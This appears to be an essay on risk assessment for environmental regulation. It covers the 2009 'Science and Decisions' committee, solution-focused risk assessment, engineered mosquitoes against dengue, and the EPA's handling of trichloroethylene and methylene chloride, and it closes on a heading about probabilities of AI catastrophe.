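In the original example, the two procedures agree. If officials plan for 30 deaths, controls prevent 15 of them, which is worth $150 million and costs $120 million, for a net benefit of $30 million. A ban prevents all 30, which is worth $300 million but costs $500 million, for a net loss of $200 million. These figures match the table because net benefit here is linear in the number of deaths, meaning that each additional death that would have occurred without regulation adds the same amount to an option's benefit. When that is true, the analyst can average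 before or after comparing the options and get the same result.

Suppose instead that the controls are a clinic that costs $160 million and can save up to 50 poisoned people a year. If officials plan for 30 deaths, they expect the clinic to save all 30, for a net benefit of $140 million. But under the first theory, 100 people are poisoned and the clinic saves 50, for a net benefit of $340 million. Under the second, it saves nobody and wastes $160 million. The true expected net benefit is (0.3 × $340 million) − (0.7 × $160 million) = −$10 million, so planning for 30 deaths would lead officials to open a clinic that they should not open.

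Like the original controls, the clinic prevents 50 deaths if the substance is lethal and none if it is harmless. The single figure misleads because the analyst has in effect evaluated the clinic in a third scenario, where 30 people are poisoned and there is a bed for each of them.

Limits of this kind are common. Hospitals have a fixed number of beds, and a substance may be harmless below some threshold. So the committee was right to warn against the practice, although it does not always lead to error. An analyst can check for the error by asking whether the effect of every option rises in proportion to the harm.

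An average also hides the value of research, even in the linear case. If the substance were known to kill exactly 30 people a year, controls would be the best option and further research would have no value. If 30 is an average of 100 and zero, finding out which is true is worth $120 million. Someone who has only the number 30 can't tell these situations apart. Nor can they account for an official who considers one disaster with 100 deaths more than twice as bad as one with 50. As the National Academies appendix acknowledges, cost-benefit analysts typically assume that such attitudes to risk don't matter, although other methods of decision analysis can include them.

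In its chapter on uncertainty, the committee offered two ways to keep the theories separate. An assessor can give the probability that the substance does no harm, along with a range for how much harm it does otherwise, or present each theory as a scenario with its own estimate and uncertainty. The committee thought more people would understand the scenarios. It also noted that assessors are drawn to uncertainties they can easily measure, such as how much water people drink, when the larger uncertainty is whether the substance causes the disease.

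### When the saving disappears

Comparing options saves little work if p is close to a switching point. The National Research Council committee said that resolving an uncertainty is valuable when the range of risk estimates includes both acceptable and unacceptable levels. The value depends on the width of the range. Suppose p is either 0.20 or 0.28, with equal probability. The best choice differs between the two values, but finding out which is right is worth only $10 million, because controls and doing nothing are almost equally good in both cases. If p is instead either 0.04 or 0.44, the average is still 0.24, but finding out is worth $50 million. An agency that knows p is very close to 0.24 can choose either option and lose little. It needs the full scientific assessment when the range is wide and includes a switching point, as it often does for a contested chemical.

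Comparing options also stops taking less knowledge when the effects of the options are as uncertain as the risk. In the original example, everyone knows that controls prevent half of any deaths. Suppose instead that they are equally likely to prevent 10% or 90%. At p = 0.3, they have to prevent 40% to break even. Their expected net benefit is still $30 million, but learning how well they work before paying for them is worth $45 million. The assessor now needs to know about both the risk and the controls, which is more than estimating the risk alone would require. This difficulty was known before 2009. The National Research Council's 1994 report quoted a Red Book passage on the "pervasive uncertainty" in these decisions, which covered the economic effects of regulations as well as the health effects of chemicals.

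The 2009 committee gave an example in which a comparison is more uncertain than either of the things compared. The benefit is probably 20, but has a 10% chance of being 10 and a 10% chance of being 40. The cost is probably 15, but has a 10% chance of being 5 and a 10% chance of being 45. The highest benefit is 4 times the lowest and the highest cost is 9 times the lowest, but the highest ratio of benefit to cost is 36 times the lowest. The most likely benefit is larger than the most likely cost, but there is an 18% chance that the cost exceeds the benefit. The committee concluded that analysts should state the probability that one option is better, instead of just declaring that it is.

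This doesn't always prevent a decision. In the committee's example, the average benefit is 21 and the average cost is 17, so officials who go by expected net benefit would still go ahead, accepting that they might be wrong. But the example shows that comparing options is not automatically easier than estimating a risk. With the two filters, the main uncertainty affected both options equally and cancelled out. The committee thought the uncertainties in a comparison are usually independent, because a chemical's toxicity has nothing to do with what it costs companies to replace it. Independent uncertainties add together. If nobody can defend even a rough figure for p or for the effect of the controls, officials may need ways to choose without probabilities.

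A comparison can also require a fuller estimate of the risk than the traditional approach did. To set a safe level without considering cost, an assessor may need only an upper bound, a figure that the risk is unlikely to exceed. But suppose the assessor in the example reports a cautious upper bound of 0.8 for p, when the best judgment is 0.3. Officials who use 0.8 will choose the ban, which appears to be worth $300 million against $280 million for controls. If p is 0.3, the ban loses $200 million a year. Some officials may want to be that cautious, but they should make that choice themselves. According to the National Academies appendix, one of decision analysts' main objections to cautious default assumptions is that they contain judgments by scientists who are not responsible for the decision.

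Finally, the best option may be missing from the list. Suppose nobody has mentioned a substitute that costs $60 million a year and prevents 90% of the deaths. At p = 0.3 its expected net benefit is $210 million, seven times that of the controls, and it is the best option whenever p is above about 0.07. Adding it also makes research less urgent, because learning for certain whether the substance kills is then worth $42 million, down from $120 million with the original three options.

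In this example, the agency gains $180 million by finding the substitute, more than it could gain from any amount of toxicology on the original three options. That supports the committee's advice to look for a wide range of options at the start. But an analyst could locate every switching point among the original options correctly and never learn that the substitute existed.

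## Does starting from the options bias or narrow the science?

A list of options may leave out the best choice, and assessors who see the list may be tempted to favour one option. The National Research Council committee expected objections like these and answered four. It thought some were misconceptions and others were legitimate.

### Few options, or a small problem

The first concern was that starting from the options could waste effort. Many laws leave the EPA only a narrow choice, and when the agency first sees a sign of harm, it may not know whether the problem is big enough to need any action.

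The committee replied that the EPA could still assess a risk just to find out how big the problem is. It thought the agency had put too much effort into dissecting risks and too little into reducing them, but it did not want the agency to go to the other extreme. It also expected that a quick screening assessment would sometimes be enough to dismiss a concern.

This reply works for small problems, partly for a reason the committee didn't give. Whether a problem is too small to act on depends on what acting would cost. Suppose a cautious screening estimate for another town's wells is a tenth of one cancer case. That would not justify a treatment plant, but if the town already owns a clean well and can switch to it for free, it may as well. An official who dismisses a problem as too small has already roughly judged the options, so writing a short list of them adds almost no work.

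The reply is weaker where the law is narrow. The committee suggested that the EPA evaluate the options it is allowed to choose and also use the framework to find out how far the law rules out better ones. Legislators might find that useful, but it means extra work on options the agency can't adopt, and some statutes don't even let it weigh costs. An agency with a long backlog has little reason to do this, so the objection is mostly right in these cases.

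### More options, more work

The second concern was "paralysis by analysis". The committee had criticised assessments for taking too long, but was now asking assessors to evaluate several options instead of one problem.

The committee replied with its usual argument that assessors could stop once they could tell the options apart. It also argued that any assessment of the same scope would require the hardest parts of the work, such as adding up exposures through air, water and food, and that once assessors had built a model to estimate the benefit of one option, they could evaluate the others in relatively little extra time.

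The last point is true when the options are similar, since an assessor can compare a filter that removes 60% of a solvent with one that removes 80% by changing one number in the model. It isn't true when an option introduces a new hazard. After the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued its rule on methylene chloride in 1997, manufacturers began promoting an unregulated substitute, 1-bromopropane, although they could have known that it was toxic to nerves and closely related to several animal carcinogens. It later proved to be a potent animal carcinogen itself. Assessors who included this substitute among the options would have had to study a second chemical almost from scratch. There was good reason to study it, because companies could switch to it whether or not anyone had assessed it, but doing so would not have saved time.

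Elsewhere in "Science and Decisions," the National Research Council committee was less reassuring about the workload, calling its own proposal "more data-intensive." It was seriously concerned that budget cuts had left the EPA unable to carry out the proposal, and it warned that there might not be enough experts in some of the methods, inside or outside the agency.

The committee also replied that if the uncertainties were too large to tell the options apart, officials would learn either that they should decide on other grounds or that they needed more research. Waiting for more research is the paralysis that critics feared, so this reply depends on officials enforcing the Phase I deadline when an influential company or another federal agency asks for one more study.

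### Who gets an option onto the list

The third concern was that the framework would not put competing groups on an equal footing. A company that might have to pay for an option can hire lawyers and toxicologists to argue against it, and the people who live beside its factory usually can't. Adam Finkel, one of the committee's members, had argued in 2007 that industry tried to deter regulators by inventing many of the best-known cases in which a regulation supposedly creates a new risk. A powerful group can therefore keep an option off the list or make a listed option look worse than it is.

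The committee accepted that groups would still differ in their power to get options listed, and that somebody could manipulate the result by restricting the list. But it said these problems arise in any process where governments, communities and industries argue over expensive decisions. Officials can already restrict the choice quietly by asking assessors to evaluate a single control they have already picked. The committee thought it would be better to draw up a wide list in public.

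"Science and Decisions" predicted an improvement only if people outside the EPA took a real part throughout and had enough technical expertise, which the agency could help them develop. The agency would also have to answer every suggested option in writing, either by estimating the option's effects or by explaining why it was "strictly dominated", meaning that another option is better on every count.

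The written answer is the most useful of these conditions, because residents could show it to a journalist or a judge. But few options are strictly dominated, meaning worse on every count. Keeping the methylene chloride vapour inside the hangar was worse overall than doing nothing, but it was better for the neighbours, so the EPA could not call it strictly dominated. The EPA would have to quantify most of the suggestions it received, which brings back the second concern, and a company could delay the decision by suggesting a dozen options.

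A little evidence suggests that residents can discuss such choices usefully. William Ruckelshaus held public meetings around a copper smelter near Tacoma, Washington, so that the EPA and the residents could decide together how much risk from its arsenic emissions was acceptable. They reportedly made a lot of progress towards a common understanding of the risks and the cost of reducing them. But copper prices fell and the smelter closed before they had finished, so nobody found out whether the meetings would have produced a better decision.

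The committee was right that its framework did not create these inequalities, but the framework could make them matter more. If assessors study only the listed options, powerful groups have more reason to fight over what gets listed. The committee also wanted a team of senior EPA officials to define a preliminary set of options, which would give those officials early influence over the list. An independent estimate of the baseline risk offers some protection, because anyone can later use it to argue for a missing option, such as a safer solvent or an AI policy that no government has considered. This is a good reason to publish the estimate even when officials don't need it to choose among the listed options.

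### Assessors who know the choices

The fourth concern was about the separation the Red Book had tried to protect. If assessors know which options are being considered, they may favour one, or their managers may press them to.

The committee answered that knowing the options does not give assessors a part in choosing among them or give officials permission to interfere with the analysis. It also pointed out that a dishonest manager who keeps analysts "in the dark" about the options can still order them to make the risk look smaller or bigger. The committee expected such orders to be harder to hide when the options are discussed, because more people would take part.

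It proposed four safeguards:

1. Clear roles. The agency would define what assessors and managers are each responsible for, and judge their performance on it.
2. Transparency. It would make the assumptions and judgments behind an assessment more widely available.
3. Documentation. It would record the rules, the milestones and the information that people relied on at each important stage.
4. Independent review. Every year the EPA would submit selected decisions to outside reviewers, who would publish their findings.

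The committee's argument shows that keeping assessors ignorant of the options is not enough to prevent bias, but ignorance may still help, because assessors sometimes skew their work without being ordered to. In the earlier example, controls become worthwhile once p, the probability that the substance kills, passes 0.24. Suppose an assessor's honest estimate is 0.26, and she knows that the head of the agency dislikes the controls. She can change the recommendation by making one or two slightly less cautious assumptions, each of which a reviewer would probably accept. An assessor who had never heard of the controls would not know how far to lower her estimate. To be sure of changing the recommendation, she would have to understate the risk by much more, and someone would be more likely to notice.

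But an honest reviewer who also knows that the decision changes at 0.24 can closely check the assumptions behind an estimate of 0.23. A published list of options therefore helps both people who want to skew the result and reviewers trying to catch them. Which effect is larger depends on how good the review is.

That makes the fourth safeguard the most important, but the committee's wording would let the EPA choose which decisions to submit. An agency that had distorted an assessment would be unlikely to submit the decision based on it, so a random sample would be better. The default assumptions that the committee kept from 1983 may do more to prevent bias in practice, because they give an assessor fewer opportunities to favor one outcome.

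### Finkel's stronger version

Finkel thought the traditional procedure carried the greater danger of bias. In 2011 he published a more radical proposal, "solution-focused risk assessment", in the journal *Human and Ecological Risk Assessment*. It starts with how good the available solutions are, rather than with how bad the problem is, as traditional assessment does. Maynard's short explanation for the public, *Solution Focused Risk Assessment and Emerging Technologies*, describes the method as analysing the good and bad consequences of what people could do about an issue, instead of only worrying about the harms of what they are doing now.

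Finkel claimed some of the same advantages that the committee did, such as natural stopping points for the analysis. But he also argued that the longer people study a risk in isolation, the more likely they are to define the problem in a way that discourages free discussion of solutions. For example, a doctor who defines a patient's problem as "uncomfortable pants" will recommend bigger pants and never think of diet and exercise.

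Finkel defined a solution more narrowly than the 2009 committee, whose definition of an option included setting an environmental standard. He did not count comparing several possible standards as evaluating solutions. In 2006, for example, the EPA considered the existing situation, an annual limit of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, and a limit of 14. He called this "trying out numbers", because a limit is only a goal, and none of the three specified what anybody would do to reach it.

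Finkel also gave more weight to the search for a globally optimal decision, which the committee had treated as an extra ambition. In his version, asking what people need is part of the ordinary method. He and his colleagues later illustrated this with bisphenol A, a chemical that can leak from plastic bottles into the water they hold. A regulator would traditionally ask how much bisphenol A to allow in the water. A solution-focused regulator might compare five bottle materials, or go further and ask how to reduce the demand for tens of billions of plastic bottles.

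The same thinking could help the town with solvent in its wells. A 2007 newspaper article proposed filtering the taps used for drinking and cooking, and allowing slightly dirtier water for toilets and laundry. Someone who starts by asking what concentration is safe in the town's water is unlikely to think of this.

But a broad search for solutions can move the burden from the polluter to the victim. An EPA report on perchlorate, a pollutant that affects the thyroid, found that giving people extra iodide might improve thyroid health more than controlling emissions or cleaning up contaminated sites. Finkel thought assessors should be able to make such comparisons, but he did not accept that measures aimed at victims should ever be preferred to measures aimed at the source. That is a judgment about fairness, which assessors can't derive from the comparison alone.

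The journal published commentaries alongside the proposal, including one by Bruce Hope, who had served on the 2009 committee with Finkel. Another, *Comments on Dr. Finkel's Paper on Solution Focused Risk Assessment (SFRA)* (2011), presented the proposal largely as a change in when assessors would have to think about solutions. On that reading, Finkel was asking for little more than the committee had. The more radical reading is that assessors can often do without a full answer to how bad the problem is. This is harder to defend, because a solution is good to the extent that it reduces a risk. Assessors therefore still have to estimate the problem to value the solution, unless one option is better whatever the size of the risk, as with the two filters at the same price.

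European researchers on water pollution adopted a milder form in *An expanded conceptual framework for solution-focused management of chemical pollution*, which recommends evaluating the options alongside a traditional risk assessment. They noted that few scientific publications had yet shown that a solution-focused approach was useful in practice.

### Engineered mosquitoes against dengue

Finkel tried to provide such evidence himself. In the conference talk *Channeling Synthetic Biology Through "Solution-Focused Risk Assessment"* (Finkel 2014), he announced six case studies of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms for human purposes. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded the work. One of the resulting papers, *A solution focused comparative risk assessment*, compares ways of controlling the mosquito that carries the dengue virus.

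The engineered option came from Oxitec, a British company. Its scientists gave male mosquitoes a gene that kills their offspring before adulthood unless the offspring get the antibiotic tetracycline. Workers raise the males on tetracycline and release them to mate with wild females, and most of the resulting offspring die. The released males don't bite. The table shows what Finkel and his colleagues found about this option and its main alternatives.

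| Option | Evidence that it works | Harm it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Insecticide spraying | Works until the mosquitoes become resistant | Poisons workers and other insects, including millions of bees in one US case |
| Clearing standing water | Helps, but needs constant labour | Puts workers at some risk |
| Releasing males sterilised by radiation | Limited, because the males are weak and compete badly for mates | Workers may release fertile mosquitoes by mistake |
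| Infecting mosquitoes with *Wolbachia* bacteria | Makes mosquitoes less able to transmit viruses | The bacteria may spread to other insects, perhaps irreversibly |
| Dengvaxia vaccine | 56% fewer cases in a trial with 10,275 children | Can make a first infection more severe |
| Oxitec's engineered males | 80% to 93% fewer mosquitoes or larvae in three places | Unknown effects on people and ecosystems |

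They also considered bed nets, which work against malaria but do little against dengue because this mosquito bites by day.

To compare two approaches, the team proposed adding together the dengue risk that remains under each approach and any new risk it creates. They would then subtract the total for the engineered mosquitoes from the total for conventional control:

(R1c + R2c) − (R1s + R2s)

Here R1 is the remaining risk, R2 is the new risk, and c and s stand for conventional and synthetic. As an invented example, suppose conventional control in a city leaves 100 dengue deaths a year and causes 5 deaths from pesticides, while the mosquitoes would leave 40 dengue deaths and cause 10 other deaths. The result is 105 − 50, so the mosquitoes would save 55 more lives a year than conventional control.

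Finkel and his colleagues never filled in this formula, because a new quantitative assessment was beyond the scope of their paper. For efficacy, they had mosquito counts but no evidence on how many fewer people caught dengue. For risk, they relied on two earlier assessments. In one, 70 experts rated 31 ways engineered mosquitoes might do harm, and judged 26 of the risks negligible, four low and one medium.

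The other came from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and concerned a different mosquito, engineered to fight malaria. CSIRO asked 24 experts for estimates and combined them into probabilities for five events. The most probable event was the inserted gene spreading through the wild mosquito population, with a worst-case probability of 1 in 5. This would not necessarily harm anyone. The median estimate for the transmission of a new blood-borne disease to humans was about 1 in 2 million, and the worst-case estimate was about 1 in 200. CSIRO did not estimate how severe such a disease would be.

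An official can't settle the comparison using these probabilities without also knowing the severity. Suppose a release of engineered mosquitoes would save 100 people from dengue (also an invented figure), and that CSIRO's estimates applied to it. At the median probability, a new disease would have to kill about 190 million people to cancel out the expected benefit. At the worst-case probability, it would have to kill about 22,000. An official could reasonably ignore the possibility of the larger death toll, but not the smaller one.

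The team tentatively favoured the engineered mosquitoes. They thought that conventional methods probably do more harm on average, but that the mosquitoes carry a small chance of something much worse. They illustrated this with two made-up risks. The first has an expected harm of about 1,650 and a 1% chance of exceeding 10,240. The second has an expected harm of about 1,480 and a 1% chance of exceeding 20,960. An official who goes by expected values will choose the second, and a more cautious one may choose the first.

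This is a reasonable judgment, but it rests on incomplete evidence, which the formula did little more than organise. The team defended a relative verdict partly by saying that most conventional approaches are just as poorly understood. But the uncertainties don't cancel, because uncertainty about how many people a pesticide poisons is unrelated to uncertainty about whether a gene will spread. Some critics have also objected to the comparison itself, saying that governments should intervene only when a new technology is unsafe or ineffective in absolute terms, and should otherwise leave the choice to the market. Finkel and his colleagues replied that governments already favour established technologies through subsidies, and that buyers find risks much harder to judge than price or usefulness.

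They accepted that they could not say in absolute terms whether the mosquitoes would reduce or increase risk, only that the mosquitoes compared well with conventional methods. That may be enough for a city deciding whether to replace its spraying programme. A city with no mosquito control would still need the absolute answer to know whether releasing the mosquitoes is better than doing nothing.

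## Did regulators adopt the approach, and did it help?

The EPA accepted most of the 2009 committee's principles but changed rather little about how its staff worked. Some of the laws it administers rule out parts of the procedure. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether the approach leads to better decisions, although the committee told the agency how to find out.

### The trials the committee wanted

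The committee expected the EPA to adopt the new framework gradually. It recommended a series of demonstration projects, in which the agency would apply the framework to real problems and then ask whether the assessments met the needs of the officials who used them, and whether those officials reached different conclusions than they would have before. The second question matters more, because if officials would have made the same choice anyway, the framework can only save time or make the choice easier to explain.

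The National Academies Press chapter on making assessments more useful also advised the EPA to compare its existing decision processes with the recommended ones. The committee thought staff would find much of the work familiar, including dose-response assessment, but life-cycle assessment would be new in many of the agency's programmes.

It is unclear whether the EPA ever ran the projects. Its main response to the committee, the *Framework for Human Health Risk Assessment to Inform Decision Making* (2014), reprinted the recommendation. That would have been a natural place to report the results of any trials, but the summary mentions none and instead cites examples of procedures that EPA programmes were already using.

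### What the EPA kept and what it dropped

The 2014 framework grew out of a meeting in 2010, where about 120 of the EPA's risk assessors and decision-makers discussed the committee's advice. When the organisers polled staff beforehand, some wanted guidance on planning and problem formulation, while others said, "We do this all the time", according to Schoeny (2012), who co-chaired the panel that wrote the framework. The panel accepted both views and collected examples of what the agency was already doing.

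The panel kept the Red Book's four steps and the conceptual distinction between assessment and management. It also told assessors and managers to identify the options early and to describe the risk under each one, including the status quo. The panel therefore adopted the committee's main points, at least in writing.

The clearest change was that the EPA dropped the confirmation of utility as a separate step. This was the committee's final check on whether an assessment could distinguish among the options. The EPA instead asked assessors to keep the work "fit for purpose" (suitable for the decision it would inform) throughout. Schoeny described this as a big lesson the panel had learned, and it makes some sense, because assessors who first ask about usefulness at the end may already have wasted years. But they could ask both throughout and at the end. Without a fixed point where someone can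 reject the assessment, a team that is behind schedule can easily persuade itself that its work is useful enough.

The framework also created no new guidance. EPA said the framework brought existing policies together in one document and did not change any science policy decision. Under the framework's general principles, public involvement "should be considered", which is weaker than the formal provisions for involving outsiders that the committee wanted at every stage.

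Some of the outside experts who reviewed a draft expected more. In EPA's *Expert Panel Comments*, M. Callahan called the draft "a disappointment, not for what it contains but for what is missing". Callahan complained that it did not advance the science as earlier EPA frameworks had. The framework for ecological assessment, for example, had introduced problem formulation.

The EPA's main worked example shows how little had to change. It describes how the agency reviews its national air quality standards, in four phases:

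1. Planning. Staff hold a workshop on the policy-relevant questions and write a plan for the review.
2. Science assessment. They review the evidence on the pollutant's effects.
3. Risk and exposure assessment. They estimate the risks in numbers, if new evidence or methods justify the work.
4. Policy assessment and rule-making. They use the earlier results to frame options for the head of the agency.

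The staff know from the start that the agency will have to keep or revise a standard, and they plan around that decision. But they frame the specific options in the last phase, after most of the scientific work. This may be a good way to review an air standard, since the 2009 committee had said that clean-air decisions might suit the traditional order. The review is still an odd example for a framework that emphasises identifying options early.

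### Workshops and a second committee

Outside the agency, the Alliance for Risk Assessment, a collaboration of risk-assessment organisations, began the "Beyond Science and Decisions" workshop series in 2010. By the organisers' own count, the first fourteen workshops brought together more than 60 organisations, and they planned a fifteenth (Alliance for Risk Assessment, 2025). Schoeny presented the EPA's draft framework at the fourth workshop.

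The first three workshops used case studies to try out methods, and one of their main products was a guide to help assessors and managers find a dose-response method that suited their problem. The guide is useful, but it mostly improves the part of the assessment that the 2009 committee left largely unchanged, and an assessor can choose an excellent dose-response method without knowing what anyone might do about the chemical.

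A second National Academies committee addressed the link between risk assessment and decisions more directly. The EPA had asked it how officials should handle uncertainty, and it responded with the Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013). The committee found that the EPA often analysed the uncertainty in its health estimates without asking whether that uncertainty could affect the decision. In some cases, including dioxin, such analyses had delayed rules. The agency paid much less attention to uncertainty about costs and technology.

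This can leave officials with precise information that doesn't help them decide. Suppose another town is considering treatment that would prevent between 14 and 18 cancers, which officials value at $10 million each (all these figures are invented). The benefit is between $140 million and $180 million, but the cost could be anywhere from $60 million to $300 million because nobody has counted the wells that need treatment. Officials could learn exactly how many cancers treatment would prevent and still not know whether to go ahead. Counting the wells would probably settle it, unless the cost turned out to fall within the range of the benefit.

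The 2013 committee therefore wanted officials to plan the analysis of uncertainty during problem formulation, when they first list their options. They would write down what is uncertain about health, technology and cost, and then decide how much analysis each uncertainty deserves. The Institute of Medicine gave them several things to consider:

- whether the decision is an emergency
- how much scientists disagree
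- whether the agency could easily reverse the decision
- how serious the harm is, since a minor illness may not justify an elaborate analysis and a fatal one may

They would also ask what kind of uncertainty they face. Research can in principle resolve some uncertainties, such as which model of a chemical's effects is right. But under what the committee called deep uncertainty, scientists disagree about the basic processes and are unlikely to agree before the decision is due. More analysis of probabilities probably won't help much then, so officials need other methods.

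This is more specific than the 2009 advice to match the detail of an assessment to the decision, but it still leaves a lot to judgment. The Institute of Medicine also found examples at other public health bodies. Analysts studying BSE, or mad cow disease, had estimated how various regulations would change the risk, and a simple assessment of melamine in infant formula had been enough for a decision. These cases show that analysts can build an assessment around a decision, but not that the resulting decisions were better than the ones officials would otherwise have made.

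### What the law permits

The 2013 committee sorted methods partly by what the law lets the EPA consider. Some statutes let it consider only health, some also let it consider available technology, and some let it compare costs and benefits. The full 2009 procedure fits the last group best.

The Clean Air Act's national air quality standards belong to the first group. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency may not consider cost when it sets the standards. States can consider cost later, when they decide which factories or vehicles must pollute less.

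An official setting an air standard therefore can't use a break-even reduction, because there is no cost to divide by the loss. Even if a limit of 14 micrograms of fine particles would leave fewer deaths than a limit of 15, the official would still not know whether 15 is safe enough. To decide that, the official needs an estimate of the risk that remains at 15 and must judge whether that risk is acceptable.

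By contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act, which covers industrial chemicals, as amended in 2016 requires the EPA to decide first whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk under its "conditions of use", such as degreasing metal or stripping paint. The agency must do this "without consideration of costs or non-risk factors", in the words of the National Law Review's *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane* (2026). If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule that removes that risk, and it considers costs and substitutes only at that stage.

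The table shows which parts of the 2009 framework each law allows.

| Step | Air quality standards | Toxic Substances Control Act since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| List the options before the assessment | Allowed, but the options are mostly different limits | Allowed, but the list can't affect the finding on risk |
| Skip the assessment if it would not change the choice | No, the EPA must review each standard every five years | No, if the EPA has made the chemical a high priority |
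| Estimate the risk that remains under each option | Allowed | Allowed, usually when the EPA writes the rule |
| Weigh cost against risk reduction | Forbidden in setting the limit | Forbidden in the finding; the EPA must consider cost in the rule, but the rule must still remove the unreasonable risk |
| Compare substitutes | Does not affect the limit | Required, as far as practicable, before the EPA bans a use |

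Congress put the finding on risk first in response to problems with the earlier law. Before 2016, the Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. The agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but two years later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban, partly because the EPA had compared it with no further regulation and neglected the options in between. Afterwards the EPA hardly tried to restrict existing chemicals under that part of the law.

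Comparing options doesn't always speed up regulation. The old Act required a comparison, and that requirement helped bring regulation almost to a halt. But the Act required much more than the 2009 committee did. The EPA had to satisfy a court that every gentler option was inadequate, whereas the committee would have let assessors stop once they could tell which option was best. So the asbestos case is mainly evidence about the effect of that burden of proof, rather than of comparing options.

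### Two solvents after 2009

Trichloroethylene and methylene chloride have passed through most of these procedures. The table gives the main events.

| Year | Trichloroethylene | Methylene chloride |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The EPA finishes its toxicity assessment and classifies the solvent as carcinogenic to humans | The EPA finishes its toxicity assessment and classifies the solvent as a likely human carcinogen |
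| 2014 | The EPA evaluates the risk from a few uses | The EPA evaluates the risk from paint stripping |
| 2019 | No rule yet | The EPA bans paint removers for consumers |
| 2020 | The EPA finds unreasonable risk from most uses | The EPA finds unreasonable risk from most uses |
| 2024 | The EPA bans all uses, some of them after long delays (December) | The EPA bans most uses (May) |
| 2026 | The EPA suspends some conditions and proposes later deadlines for others | A court strikes down the 2024 rule (September) |

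The EPA finished its toxicity assessment for trichloroethylene only about a year later than people had expected in 2009, but the general ban took another 13 years. A lack of scientific agreement can't explain all of that delay, because the agency also had to evaluate the solvent again under the 2016 law, and successive administrations had different priorities.

The EPA published the final rule on 17 December 2024. It banned most uses within a year but let some continue longer if employers protected their workers. Thirteen petitions for court review followed (Federal Register, 2026). Companies that make or use battery separators, the thin sheets between the electrodes, objected to the workplace conditions in particular. The rest of the rule took effect in March 2025, but the EPA postponed the conditions on the exempted uses five times, and in May 2026 it suspended them until the courts finish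 their review.

Meanwhile, the EPA decided to reconsider the rule. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to pause the case during the reconsideration. Borst (2026), in *Labor unions U-turn on chemical solvent case*, reported that two unions that had challenged the rule as too weak dropped their challenge in March but stayed in the case to oppose the industry groups.

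Then, in October, the EPA proposed to let some chemical manufacturers keep using trichloroethylene until the end of 2027, about a year longer than the rule allows. One reason was that some plants send by-products containing the solvent to other plants by rail. Without an extension, they might have to burn this material, and there might not be enough incinerators, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Additional Compliance Extensions for TCE Rule Amid Broader Reconsideration Effort*. The 2009 committee wanted people to look for such side effects before choosing an option. Listing them earlier might have revealed this one, though companies have an obvious reason to emphasise it now.

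The methylene chloride rule is a closer test of the committee's ideas, because the committee had guessed that regulators might settle on a non-toxic abrasive for stripping aircraft. The EPA instead let companies keep using the solvent on safety-critical aircraft parts that corrode easily, with a workplace air limit of 2 parts per million, compared with the existing limit of 25. The agency considered what the solvent was for and what could replace it, but it did so after finding the risk unreasonable.

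In *East Fork Enterprises, Inc. v. EPA*, decided in September 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down both the rule and the finding behind it. It objected to two of the EPA's methods:

- The EPA had made a single finding for the "whole chemical". The court said the law requires a separate finding for each condition of use.
- The EPA had assumed that workers wear no protective equipment, even where the record indicated that they do.

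The second objection is about how to define the baseline risk. Suppose a solvent would cause 10 cancers among workers with no protection and 1 if they all wore respirators. If 90% of them already do, the baseline is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 cancers. An official who is allowed to weigh costs, and who values each cancer prevented at $10 million, would find a $50 million ban worthwhile against a baseline of 10 but not against one of 1.9. The EPA could defend assuming no protection by saying that respirators are one of the options a rule could require. Either way, someone has to decide which existing precautions to include in the baseline and which to treat as regulatory options.

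The first objection has mixed implications for the 2009 approach. Separate findings for each use match the decisions the EPA makes, because it often bans some uses and allows others. But a worker may be exposed through several uses, each with a risk that looks tolerable on its own. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group and a party to the trichloroethylene case, makes a related criticism in its *TSCA CRA Framework Report*. It classes the EPA's 2014 evaluations of both solvents as the narrowest kind of assessment, and wants the agency to work up to assessing all relevant exposures together.

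The EPA had itself proposed in September 2025 to return to separate findings and to change how it treats protective equipment. It sent the final version on 4 November 2026 to the White House budget office, which was still reviewing it when the Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) appeared on 23 November.

Neither the court's reading nor the new rule requires the EPA to compare solvents at the start. In August 2026 the agency released a draft evaluation of trans-1,2-dichloroethylene, which manufacturers sell in blends that replace older degreasing solvents. According to the National Law Review, the EPA preliminarily found that 19 uses of the chemical contribute significantly to an unreasonable risk to workers. Some companies may therefore have replaced one solvent that the EPA wants to restrict with another. An assessor who began by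 asking how to degrease metal safely would have included both solvents in the same comparison.

### Evidence on results

EPA predicted in 2014 that its framework "ultimately will result in better, more transparent choices". It supported this prediction with examples of existing practice, but did not measure choices made with and without the framework.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added the EPA's chemical assessments to its list of high-risk programmes in January 2009. Its reviews have mostly examined whether the agency finishes assessments on time and has enough staff, but an agency can finish more assessments without making better decisions. The 2013 committee came closer to evaluating the approach when it found that the EPA often ignored the decision in its uncertainty analyses. That finding suggests the agency had not changed much in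 the first four years, but it can't show what would have happened if it had.

The histories of the two solvents don't provide a fair comparison either. Between 2009 and 2024, Congress rewrote the law, the presidency changed hands three times, and the EPA never applied the whole 2009 procedure to either chemical. The rules came slowly, but for these reasons their pace isn't evidence for or against the framework.

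A fair test would compare similar decisions prepared both ways. The EPA could take 20 contaminated sites and have assessors start from a list of options at 10 of them, chosen at random, and from the risk at the other 10. Outside reviewers could then compare how long the work took, how many options officials considered, and how much risk reduction they expected per dollar. Better still, two teams could assess the same site separately, one using each approach, which would show directly whether the order of the work changed the recommendation. These comparisons would answer the committee's question of whether officials reach different conclusions, though they wouldn't prove that fewer people got cancer.

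The EPA is probably less able to run such a test than it was in 2009. In July 2025 it announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development. That office housed the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), the programme that produced the agency's toxicity assessments of trichloroethylene, methylene chloride and formaldehyde.

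## What can a standalone probability of AI catastrophe tell a regulator?

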